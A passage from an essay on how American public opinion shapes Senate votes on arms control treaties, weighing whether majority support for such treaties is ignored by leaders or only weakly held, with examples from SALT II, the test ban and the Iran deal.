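Politicians sometimes expect voters to care about treaty votes. When William Roth, a Delaware Republican about to seek re-election, voted against the test ban treaty in 1999, his Democratic colleague Joseph Biden said, "Bingo! That's $200,000 worth of ads." Roth lost his seat the next year, but his opponent was the state's sitting governor, and nobody can say how much his vote contributed to the defeat.

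### An ignored majority or a soft one

On one reading of this evidence, American leaders have ignored what the public wants. Most Americans, including most Republican voters, have supported arms control under successive presidents and through decades of bad relations with Moscow. In 2004 most Republicans supported the test ban that nearly all Republican senators had voted against, and in 2019 the government left the missile treaty against the wishes of most voters.

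The other reading is that majority support exists mainly in polls, and that people adopt their leaders' views once a real agreement is in dispute. Support for SALT II had already fallen sharply before the argument over the Soviet brigade in Cuba, and by September 2015 hardly any Republicans approved of the Iran deal. Opinions on nuclear weapons can also be hard to reconcile. In a 2015 survey, nearly 60 per cent of Americans backed a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers, yet other surveys find majorities for abolishing nuclear weapons.

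Both readings are partly right because they describe different opinions. The public's wish for verified limits on dangerous weapons seems real and fairly stable, but support for a particular agreement is much less so, especially when people know little about it and hear mainly from its critics. A senator can therefore vote against a popular treaty without believing that voters are wrong about arms control in general, and with some confidence that many voters who ask for an explanation will accept it.

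Weakly held public opinion can also help a treaty. In 1987 most of the Republican presidential candidates attacked the missile agreement, but Reagan defended it, and few Republican voters turned against him. Carter's treaty had started with the same 72 per cent support as Reagan's, but Carter could not get the Senate's leading defence specialists to defend it, and some of the strongest criticism came from his own party.
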